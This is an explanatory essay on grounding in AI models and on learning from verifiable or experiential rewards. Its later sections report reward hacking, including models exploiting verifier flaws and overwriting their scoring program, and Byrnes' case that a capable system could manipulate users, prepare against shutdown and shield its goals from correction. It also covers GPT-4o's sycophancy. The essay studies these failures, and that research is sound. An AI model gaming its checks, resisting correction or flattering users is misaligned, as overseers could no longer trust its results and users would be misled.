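On this account, a model doesn't need senses to refer to things, and having them isn't enough. CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with their captions, connects the word "dog" to pictures of dogs. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP refers to dogs, because its training rewarded only correct matching. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about Othello. If a model can come to represent the board because this helps it predict moves, another model should be able to come to represent dogs because this helps it match captions.

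They are more convincing about SayCan, a robot system from 2022. A language model splits a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software moves the robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so attaching it to a robot changed nothing about its words. By contrast, Hill and colleagues (2020) trained a program that explored a virtual room and received the sentence "This is a dax" when it looked at a certain object. It earned a reward if it later picked up the right object on request. Success depended on what was in the room, so the program's "dax" plausibly refers to the object.

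Current robot models are more like Hill's program. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on a combination of camera images, the robot's own posture, language and sequences of actions. At least some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière also concede that text-only models differ substantially from living things in depending completely on people for their connection to the world.

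A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, asks why the argument doesn't apply to any simple controller, such as the circuit that keeps an oven at 200 degrees. Engineers also choose its settings because they lead to successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they hold that having meaningful states doesn't require a mind. But accepting it would make their conclusion less informative, because a language model's "dog" would then refer to dogs in roughly the way that a state of the oven represents heat. Most people who wonder whether a chatbot means what it says are asking about something more than that.

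Their account also implies that no quiz could test for reference. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting numbers happen to match a trained chatbot's numbers exactly. It would give the same answers as the chatbot, but its words wouldn't refer to anything, because the network has no history. If this is right, a high benchmark score is not by itself evidence of reference.

Other philosophers doubt that the problem is solved. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks language models still face the problem. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that an expression such as "bank" has several possible meanings, that only a speaker's intention settles which one applies, and that language models have no such intentions. If this objection is right, giving a model a camera wouldn't help, because it could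 see a riverbank without intending to talk about it.

### Could something think without senses?

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the more general idea that a being can think only if it has had the capacity to sense. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could also think about itself, causes, and whether something outside it causes its thoughts. If such a being is possible, thinking doesn't require senses.

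The argument relies on the principle that if we can coherently imagine something, it is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Chalmers considers several potential reasons, including the view of some psychologists that all human concepts are partly sensory. The evidence favours the weaker view that some concepts are sensory and others, such as mathematical ones, mostly aren't. Even if every human concept were sensory, a machine's might not be. Chalmers admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because scientists might still discover that thinking has some hidden nature that involves the senses. No actual human is a pure thinker, and Chalmers thinks a person born without any senses would very likely never learn to think.

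A pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red" or "loud", and perhaps not space. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him. Chalmers then gives it the ability to read and write, which makes it more like a language model. Once it receives sentences about Obama, it can use the name and think about him, because the name's history leads back to him. It still can't fully grasp "red", and it can't look at a cup and think "that cup". A robot with a camera could, so senses do allow one kind of reference, direct reference to a particular object in view.

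Chalmers concludes only that a lack of senses isn't enough to rule out thought in language models. They might still fail to think for other reasons, such as a lack of consciousness. Whether a language model lacks senses also depends on how "senses" is defined, since text is a kind of input from the outside world.

### What models learn from text alone

Researchers can more easily test whether text contains enough information about colours or directions than whether a model's words refer to them. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) used a standard map of colours, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They compared these distances with those between the vectors that text-trained models assign to the colours' names. The two patterns were significantly similar, more so for warm colours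 than for cool ones, so people's writing evidently contains some information about how colours look.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, gave text-only models a few examples of words applied to a very simple world. For instance, an example might show a grid of 0s containing a single 1 and label the 1's position "left". They then tested the models on related words missing from the examples, such as "right". For colours, the examples paired names with the amounts of red, green and blue that produce each colour on a screen. Small models did badly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often apply the new words correctly.

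GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from web pages. To check this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, which gave every colour the wrong code but kept the relations between colours. They also assigned the codes at random, which destroyed those relations. GPT-3 did much better with the rotated codes than with the random ones, so it was using the relations between colours. As with "left" and "right", text can teach how the words relate to each other, and a handful of examples can then connect the whole set to a world.

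Both studies are good evidence against step 3 of the octopus argument, at least for colours and directions. They show how well a model can perform without sensory training, but not that its colour words referred to colours before it was given the examples, or that it has any experience of colour.

### What pictures add

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues tested how much a model could learn from one child's point of view. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that an Australian child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and supplied 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from the parents. They trained a network to produce similar vectors for a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and different vectors for ones that didn't.

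In the test, the network received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7%. The network trained on the child's data scored only 34.7% on pictures of 64 kinds of object against a plain background.

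The shuffled version shows that the network learned from the match between words and sights. This is roughly the mechanism that Harnad proposed for "horse", and it worked for some words with surprisingly little data. The experiment doesn't show that sights are necessary, since a text-only model can't take a test made of pictures. The network also depended on people's choices. The child chose where to look, the parents tended to name what the child was looking at, and someone transcribed what they said. Human annotators had also labelled the test frames, so the reference answers were again people's labels.

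In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared text-only models with models also trained on images. They had the models rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some ratings measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting the thing a word refers to is. Others measured how much people experience it through each sense, such as smell or touch, or through actions with each part of the body, such as the hands or feet.

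The models' ratings were most like people's on dimensions that don't involve the body, less similar for the senses, and least similar for actions. Models trained on images were closer to people than text-only models were on dimensions related to vision. The two groups also differed in other ways, so images may not explain the whole improvement.

This is the best evidence here that text leaves something out. But the ratings are people's reports of how they use their bodies, and a model could be wrong about that while its words still refer to the right things. Someone paralysed since birth might rate the foot's role in "kick" differently from a footballer, but both would be talking about kicking. So the results bear on how closely a model's knowledge resembles a person's, and hardly at all on what its words refer to.

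Other comparisons have found little benefit from images. Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations are. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six areas tested, and GPT-4's training on images gave it no special advantage for colours. Xu and colleagues' results may differ because people write a lot about which colours look alike but rarely mention which parts of the body they use.

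Chalmers notes that vision also made little difference to GPT-4's scores on written tests such as law exams. OpenAI's 2023 report gives the versions with and without vision the same score on the bar exam, 298 out of 400. On the math section of the GRE, an American test for graduate applicants, the version with vision scored 163 out of 170 and the version without it scored 157. Some of that advantage may come from seeing the figures in the questions rather than from a better grasp of mathematics.

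How much sensory input improves performance therefore depends on the task. A robot that has to pick up a cup needs to detect where the cup is, which it can't learn by reading, but a model that answers questions about contract law gains little from photographs.

### Knowing what red looks like

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black and white room and learned all the physical facts about colour from books. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. People disagree about what exactly she learns, but few would say that her word "red" referred to nothing before she left.

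People blind from birth learn colour words without seeing colours. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" for a banana, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be the same colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Their reasoning was also similar for made-up objects. The blind participants must have learned much of this through language, although, unlike a text-only model, they also had hearing, touch and a body.

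So people can refer to colours and reason well about them without ever having seen one. Someone born blind lacks the experience of seeing colour, and none of the experiments on models measured experience. A model with a perfect map of colour similarities would give the same answers whether or not it felt anything. Adding a camera doesn't settle whether a model experiences colour either. Chalmers observes that an image file is just another digital input, and that whether a model experiences red when it processes one depends partly on whether the model is conscious at all.

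## Can feedback from the world replace human labels?

Sensors can give an AI system feedback on the results of its actions, whether or not they also affect what its words mean. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will become far more capable once they learn mainly from this feedback instead of from human text and ratings. Silver helped build AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. He has since left Google DeepMind to found the start-up Ineffable Intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

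### Judging before and after the fact

Silver and Sutton call a person's rating of a chatbot's answer human prejudgement, because the rater decides before anyone has seen the consequences. A doctor might approve a health assistant's advice without learning whether the patient slept better. A grounded reward comes from what happens afterwards. For a health assistant, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor could use the student's exam results, and a program that looks for stronger materials could use measurements such as tensile strength.

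"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that having people rate a system's actions before seeing the results usually limits its performance, because the system can't discover strategies that its raters underrate. AlphaZero, for example, often gives up chess pieces for a long-term advantage in position. A rater who mostly counts pieces would mark these moves down, and training on the ratings would make them rarer. AlphaZero learned from the results of its games instead, so sacrifices that helped it win became more common.

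A model trained on human ratings can become much better than its raters, because many people can recognise a funny joke or a correct proof that they could never have written. But the ratings can't teach it anything that the raters fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton imagine that a model trained on experts' answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in religious terms. People moved beyond such explanations by running experiments and observing the results.

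A grounded reward can still come from a person. Silver and Sutton include a user's report of whether a cake tasted good, how tired they were after exercise or how much their head hurt. An expert's opinion of the cake recipe doesn't count, because the expert gives it before the cake is baked. The distinction depends on whether the person judges before or after the consequ-ence occurs. A user who clicks "thumbs up" after laughing at a chatbot's joke is reporting a consequence, but clicking it after reading the chatbot's investment advice is a guess about whether the advice is good. Some grounded rewards are human labels, like the knee patients' reports of their own pain that Pierson and colleagues used.

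Some of the other examples also depend on human judgement. Examiners write the questions and the answer key, so a tutor that learns from exam results also learns from the examiners' mistakes. The measurements of new materials would come from a simulator built on people's current theories. If those theories are wrong about some alloy, the system may design a material that is strong only in the simulator.

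For a system meant to reduce global warming, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward based on measured carbon dioxide levels. This is closer to feedback from the world, but carbon dioxide levels also depend on what everyone else does, and a new invention might take decades to have a visible effect on them. A climate scientist could rate the same invention in an afternoon. Developers often have to choose between a quick opinion that may be wrong and a slow measurement that is hard to interpret, and someone also has to choose what to measure.

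### "There's no ground truth"

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton made the stronger claim that language models have no ground truth.

Sutton starts from how we find out that we are wrong. We can predict what will happen and then see whether it does. If we have a goal, such as winning a game, some moves are better than others, and the result helps to show which. Sutton thinks language models have neither check, because they learn what a person wrote in a given situation, and nothing that happens after they reply shows what they should have said. Without a goal, he argues, "There's no right thing to say." He also rejects the common view that imitating people gives a model useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an early guess about the truth and he thinks there is no truth here to guess at.

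Patel replied that a model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) can be wrong. The model gives a probability to every possible token, and the training algorithm makes a larger correction when the model gave the actual token a lower probability. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

Patel is right that training on text has a ground truth, at least in the ISO/IEC sense. But Sutton is right that the correct prediction needn't be true or useful, because it only has to match the text, as the example of Sydney as Australia's capital showed. Text can also record events. In a weather station's log, the next token may be Tuesday's temperature, and in the transcript of a conversation it may be the start of the other person's reply. Sutton's claim that language models don't predict how people will respond is therefore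 too strong.

Sutton's claim is more accurate for a model already in use. Patel pointed out that if you ask a model how it expects a user to respond, it will answer. Sutton said that this isn't a real prediction because the model won't change if the user responds differently. The model can adjust within the conversation, since the surprising reply becomes part of its input. But its weights normally stay the same, so it learns nothing it could use with the next person. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel accepts that this lack of continual learning is a basic gap.

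Patel also concedes there that predicting human text is not the same as learning from ground truth. He asks instead whether it helps a model learn from ground truth later, and gives the example of two Go programs. AlphaGo started from human games and became better than any human, and AlphaZero became better still without them. Human data wasn't necessary, but it didn't stop AlphaGo from surpassing humans. Sutton expects language models that start from human text to be overtaken too, because in his experience researchers get locked into methods that use human knowledge and then lose to methods that make better use of computing power.

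Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch, though. Even when two beginners play at random, one of them wins, so every game gives them something to learn from. Random typing, by contrast, almost never produces a working program. AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's leading example, also started with human data. It first saw about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel is probably right that imitation is a useful start, even if later systems manage without it.

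Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of intelligence. According to a comment in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the two talked past each other because Patel was thinking of science and engineering while Sutton was thinking of infants. Sutton made an exception for mathematics, agreeing that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. Developers now give models many goals of this kind, so his objection no longer applies to tasks where a program can check the result.

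### Rewards from an automatic check

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the rater with a program called a verifier. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of how verifiers go wrong. For a maths question with the stored answer 12, a typical version of the training works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the question, for example eight.
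2. The verifier finds the final result in each answer and compares it with 12. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
3. The training algorithm calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / std.
4. It makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

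If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would get zero reward on all eight answers nearly every time, which is why training on human text first helps so much.

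The stored answer is an ordinary label, and it can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements about steps in mathematical reasoning. For a programming task, the verifier usually runs tests that somebody has to write. Patel describes the training tasks as "human furnished playgrounds" and became more sceptical of them within months. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that an industry now builds practice tasks for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He thinks this approach is doomed if a system that learns like a person is close.

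Formal proof is the strongest case for automatic checking. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether it looks plausible. In November 2026, an AI system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson reports in the blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

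But Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone who understands the problem still has to confirm that the statement means what people intended. Suppose a mathematician wants to state that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally writes "above 2 and below 2". No number fits this description, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof.

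The opposite mistake makes a true claim impossible to prove. Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement that a − b + b always equals a, which is true in ordinary arithmetic, is then false. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal mathematics that reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some defects allowed empty proofs, and others made the task impossible.

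### How much do random errors matter?

Most verifiers are less reliable than Lean. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares text may reject one of them. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in a different form. One verifier also accepted results off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more. Tests for computer programs more often err by passing faulty code, although OpenAI also found tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct solutions.

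If a verifier's errors are random, a model can learn surprisingly well from it. Suppose it passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. Since the algorithm compares answers within a group, what matters is the difference between these averages:

J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

A perfect verifier would have a J of 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that as long as J is positive, random errors mostly slow the model down without changing what it eventually learns. At zero, the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Below zero, wrong answers receive higher rewards than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

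The evidence partly supports this. In one study in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 75.9% when trained without the errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar results for programming. The best average test score was 0.892 with 5% of each kind of error and 0.869 with 30% of each, though these figures come from single training runs. But a Llama model in the first study collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4, so the formula evidently leaves out something about the model.

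### Better scores from random rewards

A stranger result came from rewards that had nothing to do with the answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the usual way but changed what earned a reward of 1:

| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Matching the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
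| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (half of all answers, chosen at random) | 21.4 points |
| Putting something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 points |

Random rewards have a J of zero, so the model shouldn't have learned anything from them. Yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. With Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards almost never helped and sometimes lowered the scores.

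Random rewards can't show which answers are correct, so they must have brought out something the Qwen model could already do. Shao and colleagues found one candidate in the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did this in about 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, even with random rewards, it wrote code more than 90% of the time.

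In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to a limit in the training algorithm. To keep training stable, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has changed by a certain proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can fall to 72% before the limit stops it, but its upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. The limit therefore blocks some downward pushes on that token and no upward ones. A token with a probability of 1% has limits on both sides, at 0.8% and 1.2%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so over time the model does more of whatever it already did most.

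Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, which is that the model's training data included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

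Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised. The model improved steadily with correct rewards and quickly got worse with reversed ones, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They conclude that contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, explains the earlier gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this by analysing the network's layers to trace how spurious rewards can trigger memorised answers.

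The evidence of memorisation is very strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't completely rule out other explanations. A habit of writing code that never runs may help less with long calculations than with MATH-500's word problems. A better comparison is AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limits on updates mainly change how certain the model is of its answers. That could help with both memorised answers and good habits, so the explanations are compatible.

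These results came from small, older models, but other experiments can have the same problem. If a new kind of reward raises a model's score, researchers should check whether random rewards do the same. They should also try several models, as both teams recommend, and use questions that are newer than the training data. Otherwise they may credit the verifier with something the model had already learned from human text.

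### Errors a model can exploit

If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, the errors make little difference, because the model has no pattern to exploit. But if the verifier accepts every answer that contains the word "python", and 1% of wrong answers happen to contain it, the model can learn to write "python" every time and get full reward even when its answers are wrong.

Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested almost exactly this. With a sound verifier, the model solved 85.6% of a set of arithmetic tasks. With a verifier that wrongly rewarded "python", it solved only 0.6% by the end. When the verifier rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it didn't earn enough reward. An error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading, because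 the harm depends on whether the model can find the error and how much reward it gains from it.

Real tests with gaps don't always cause this problem. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, has tests that miss some faulty programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that when models trained against these tests, the gaps raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2 points. The amount of reward that went to faulty programs stayed flat, so the model apparently didn't learn to look for the gaps.

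Language models that serve as verifiers are often easier to fool. Some accept an answer that consists only of a colon, and others accept one because its opening looks promising. In one experiment, 94% of the trained model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:", because the verifier tended to accept them. A person would have noticed the problem after a few examples, but the training program received only the high rewards.

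Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The cat flap from the beginning, which earns a reward whenever its chip reader registers the household's cat, might learn to open just far enough for the cat to put its head through, then close again so that the cat tries again. It could earn five rewards this way without ever letting the cat into the house. The reward comes from a real sensor and a real cat, so grounding alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. The owner could allow only one reward per hour, but the flap might then learn another way to exploit the reward.

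A model with access to a computer may also be able to change the verifier. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a small model could overwrite the program that scored it. It eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts, while solving only 1.2% of the tasks. Current commercial models cheat far less often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, gives a rate of 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's newest model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is what we would expect from a model trained with such graders.

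### Tasks without a checker

For many tasks, such as deciding which research project is worth doing, nobody knows how to write a verifier. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They write that for such tasks "we have to use human judgment as ground truth".

Baig and colleagues had a language model write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion, barely better than chance. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the preferences that researchers felt strongly about. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to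 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on a set of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Models seem to give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question and too little to whether it is a good idea. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is hard to tell which models have better judgement.

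The 77% figure excludes the proposals that researchers found hardest to separate, so people would probably agree less often on an ordinary set of applications. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More importantly, if most researchers overrate a fashionable method, a model that correctly rates it lower will lose points. Silver and Sutton's ceiling applies here too, because the researchers judged the proposals before anyone had carried them out.

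AI systems do much better at safety research when they can measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, for which benchmarks already existed. The best methods reduced the problems significantly. The agents could try an idea, check the score and try again, which nobody can do with an untested proposal. Ordinary office work may have a similar problem. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

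Researchers could get a grounded reward for a pair of proposals by carrying out both and comparing the results. That could take two teams several months, and people would still have to judge which result was more useful. This would be far too slow for training a model, but it would be worth doing for a few pairs to see how often the experienced researchers had picked the better project.

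## Does learning from experience settle questions of value?

Any system that learns from experience needs someone to judge its results, because experience shows what follows from an action but not which consequences are good. If developers replace human ratings with measured results, the people who choose and weight the measurements make the value judgement instead.

Suppose a fitness assistant like Silver and Sutton's earns its reward from resting heart rate and sleep alone, and has tried two exercise plans for a month each. Plan A lowered the user's heart rate by 6 beats a minute but cost them half an hour of sleep a night. Plan B lowered it by only 2 beats but added half an hour of sleep. To turn these results into a single reward, the developer has to decide how many beats an hour of sleep is worth:

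| | Reward if an hour of sleep is worth 2 beats | Reward if an hour of sleep is worth 6 beats |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Plan B | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

The measurements are the same in both columns, but the better plan changes. The two plans tie when an hour of sleep is worth 4 beats. Better sensors would give a more accurate estimate of each plan's effects, but no reading of heart rate or sleep can show whether that hour of sleep is worth more or less than 4 beats.

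Further research can sometimes determine the weight. Suppose cardiologists found that an extra hour of sleep prevents as many heart attacks as a pulse that is 5 beats slower. Someone who cares only about avoiding heart attacks should choose plan B. But the research settles the choice only because this person already has a definite aim. Someone training for a race could accept every finding and still prefer plan A.

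### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers took Hume to mean that no value judgement follows logically from facts alone. Other readers think he was claiming less, perhaps only that abstract reasoning can't discover virtue and vice. The fitness example depends only on the modest point that the weight isn't among the measurements.

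Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of seeing Ahmed standing in a queue and, a few minutes later, holding an ice cream. You learn that queueing there gets you ice cream, but that gives you no reason to join the queue unless you already want some. Learning what other people feel likewise gives you no reason to help them unless you already want to, since hunters also work out what an animal wants, in order to kill it. Byrnes adds that most people do feel some pull to copy those they admire, because humans have built-in social drives. A system trained on heart rates wouldn't have such drives unless its developers found a way to put them into the reward.

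Sutton seems to accept that the reward comes from outside the learning process. When Patel asked what reward a general learning system would have, Sutton replied, "The reward function is arbitrary." In chess the reward is for winning, for a squirrel it may be for getting nuts, and for animals in general it has to do with pleasure and pain. Sutton would add a reward for understanding one's environment better. He presumably meant that the method works with any reward, not that every reward is equally good. But in reinforcement learning, he told Patel, the right thing to do is whatever gets you reward. Whoever chooses the reward therefore also decides what counts as right, and this weakens his contrast with language models, which he says have no ground truth.

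Later in the interview, Patel suggested giving AI systems prosocial values, and Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Sutton then proposed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is also a value judgement, and an attractive one, but a reward for winning at chess would not teach it to a machine.

In a 2023 discussion with the philosopher Julia Haas, Sutton applied the idea of reward to human morality. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, they suggested that our sense of right and wrong depends on the rewards we associate with it, such as other people's approval when we don't leave litter. This may well explain how people acquire their moral views, but it doesn't show which views are right, because a village can also reward someone for driving out a family of another religion.

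### Letting the user adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton propose a reward with two levels instead of weights that developers fix permanently. At the lower level, the assistant learns to increase a combination of measurements, such as heart rate and sleep. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts that combination. Suppose an hour of sleep starts out worth 2 beats, so the assistant chooses plan A. After a month, the user has a slower pulse but reports being exhausted and miserable. The program then raises the value of an hour of sleep to 5 beats, and the assistant switches to plan B.

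This design is sensible because few people could say in advance how many heartbeats an hour of sleep is worth, but most can tell when they are exhausted. A few complaints can also steer a large amount of automatic learning. Silver and Sutton think the same mechanism could stop a system that is pursuing the wrong goal. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the whole earth. They argue that if the reward were adjustable, signs of human concern would change the goal before that happened. They compare this with the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits a loophole, and they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

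The proposal supports the relocation argument more than it refutes it, because it replaces the raters' opinions with the user's satisfaction. The user has a great advantage over a rater, having lived with the plan. But somebody still has to decide whose satisfaction counts. If plan A involves a treadmill at five in the morning, it may disturb the neighbours downstairs. Somebody also has to decide when to ask, since a user might be delighted after a week but injured after six months.

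Byrnes also expects the design to fail because a very capable system would hack its reward. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the system could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on sleep, the system could drug the user. If it depends on good feedback from the user, the system could get that by threats or manipulation. Byrnes imagines the upper level as two buttons, "good" and "bad", that set the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, and calls the possible weights "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every set of weights would lead a powerful system to do something terrible, choosing among them more cleverly doesn't help.

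In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a system that understood people's distress would change course if it started making too many paperclips, though Silver doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the system could also earn more reward by changing people so that they showed less distress. Byrnes adds that the developers couldn't rely on switching it off, because a good planner would expect that and prepare for it.

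The correction might also come too late. A system that plans ahead uses a learned estimate of how much reward each plan will bring, and this estimate can differ from the actual reward. Byrnes compares such a system to people who refuse to try an addictive drug. The drug would feel rewarding, but they judge the plan to take it by what they value now. Some addicts even take medicine that blocks the drug's effect. A system could similarly protect its existing goals from its developers.

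Byrnes agrees that testing a system and then correcting its reward works well today and will for a while. Byrnes's prediction of disaster depends on two claims, that AI will become able to deceive or overpower the people who correct it and that every available reward would be dangerous for such an AI to pursue. To support the second claim, Byrnes mostly gives examples and challenges readers to write down a reward that nobody can exploit. The challenge is a good one, but it doesn't prove the claim. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, since human brains also learn from reward and most humans care about one another, but says nobody yet knows how to write it.

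This problem is separate from the choice of weights. Nobody thinks a tracker on a paint shaker makes anyone fitter, so the difficulty is in writing down a value everyone already shares. Two people who disagree about whether to give up sleep for a slower pulse would still disagree even if the system followed its instructions perfectly.

### When users' ratings became a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had become too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

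OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose an honest answer earns 8 from the main reward and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer earns 6 and 8. The honest answer scores higher, 8.5 to 6.8, if approval counts a tenth as much as the main reward, but the flattering answer scores higher, 14 to 13, if the two count equally.

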